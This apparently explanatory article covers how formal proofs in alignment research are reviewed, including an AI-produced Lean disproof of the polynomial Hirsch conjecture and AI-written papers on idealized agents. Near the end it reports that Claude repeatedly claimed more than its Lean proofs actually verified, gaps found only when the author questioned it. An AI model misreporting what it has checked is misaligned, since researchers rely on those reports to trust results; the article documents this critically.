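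LessWrong's annual review has done more for formal work. It began in December 2019 with posts from 2018, so that readers would judge each post with at least a year's hindsight. The review of posts from 2019 prompted Turner to rewrite his explanation of the power-seeking theorems. But the review does not assign referees to check proofs, and it is slow. On the same schedule, the false resampling theorem of August 2025 would first come up for review in December 2026, more than a year after Gillen and Harwood refuted it.

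New venues such as ILIAD's proceedings and the Alignment journal are meant to provide more deliberate reviewing. Gillen and Harwood needed 20 hours to find a flaw in the resampling proof. At the fees the journal's founders planned, a referee who spent that long would earn between $25 and $100 an hour.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A result from optimization shows how much of this labour formal proof can save when the definitions are not in doubt. Many planning problems amount to finding the best corner of a polyhedron, usually in many dimensions. The simplex method, a standard algorithm, moves from corner to corner along the edges. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that any two corners are joined by a path whose number of edges is at most some polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and flat sides.

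On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which passed a check in Lean. The optimization researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), called the conjecture one of the two big open problems in the field. The mathematician Gil Kalai announced the result in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026). A disproof has to show that, for every polynomial, some polyhedron needs a longer path than the polynomial allows. A single polyhedron is not enough, because a larger polynomial would accommodate it.

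"Polyhedron", "edge" and "polynomial" have had settled meanings for generations, so a specialist can compare the formal statement with the conjecture without following the proof, and rely on Lean to check the proof itself. In agent foundations, the definition is often the new contribution, so a reader who checks a theorem about trust between two reasoners must also decide whether the formula for "trust" matches what the word means.

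### AI-written proofs about idealized agents

Some authors now report which parts of a paper the software has checked and which a person has read. For the mathematics paper *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs, drafted the text and wrote the Lean code. Systems from two companies reviewed each other's work. The author chose the questions, read the main text in full and checked the main Lean definitions and statements. Notes published with the code match each numbered result to its formal version and list the differences, such as explicit constants where the text gives only a rate of growth. The paper also identifies which of other people's results it uses without a formal proof.

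*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) has a similar list. Lean has checked, among other results, that a certain learner stops with the correct answer after at most *N* − 1 questions to a teacher, the number it would need if each question ruled out only one of *N* possibilities. The formalization does not yet cover all of the paper's statements. One missing piece is a proof that the project's model of machines with oracles corresponds to the standard one. Without that proof, readers have to trust that some of the checked theorems apply to standard oracle machines.

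The 2026 LessWrong post *what comes with cheap math* describes a less finished project on logical induction. The post's author and Anson Berns spent about two months using AI, mainly Claude Opus 4.8, to study when one logical inductor should trust another. They hoped to model when people can justifiably trust an AI system. They translated a philosophical account of when to defer to someone else's judgment into the setting of logical induction. Berns concentrated on negative results and the author on positive ones.

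The author asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, but had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal theorem statements. The author studied the ordinary-language proofs and questioned Claude about whether the Lean versions matched them. Several times, these questions exposed big gaps between what Claude had claimed and what Lean had verified, and the author expected that more remained. In these cases, the kernel had correctly checked the formal statements, but they differed from what the text claimed.

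Besides checking that the Lean code matches the written explanation, the author wanted to check that the explanation matches the intuition behind it and that the intuition matches reality. Even if all the mathematics is right, the model takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and leaves out updateless reasoning and self-fulfilling predictions. The author warned that an impressive mathematical model was once a sign that someone had thought carefully about a subject, and that AI has made it a weaker sign.

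The author was not confident that the work had gone faster than ordinary research. The two collaborators released their AI conversations, summaries and meeting recordings so that others could examine or extend the results. The author was rewriting the results by hand and expected a rough draft to take at least another couple of weeks.
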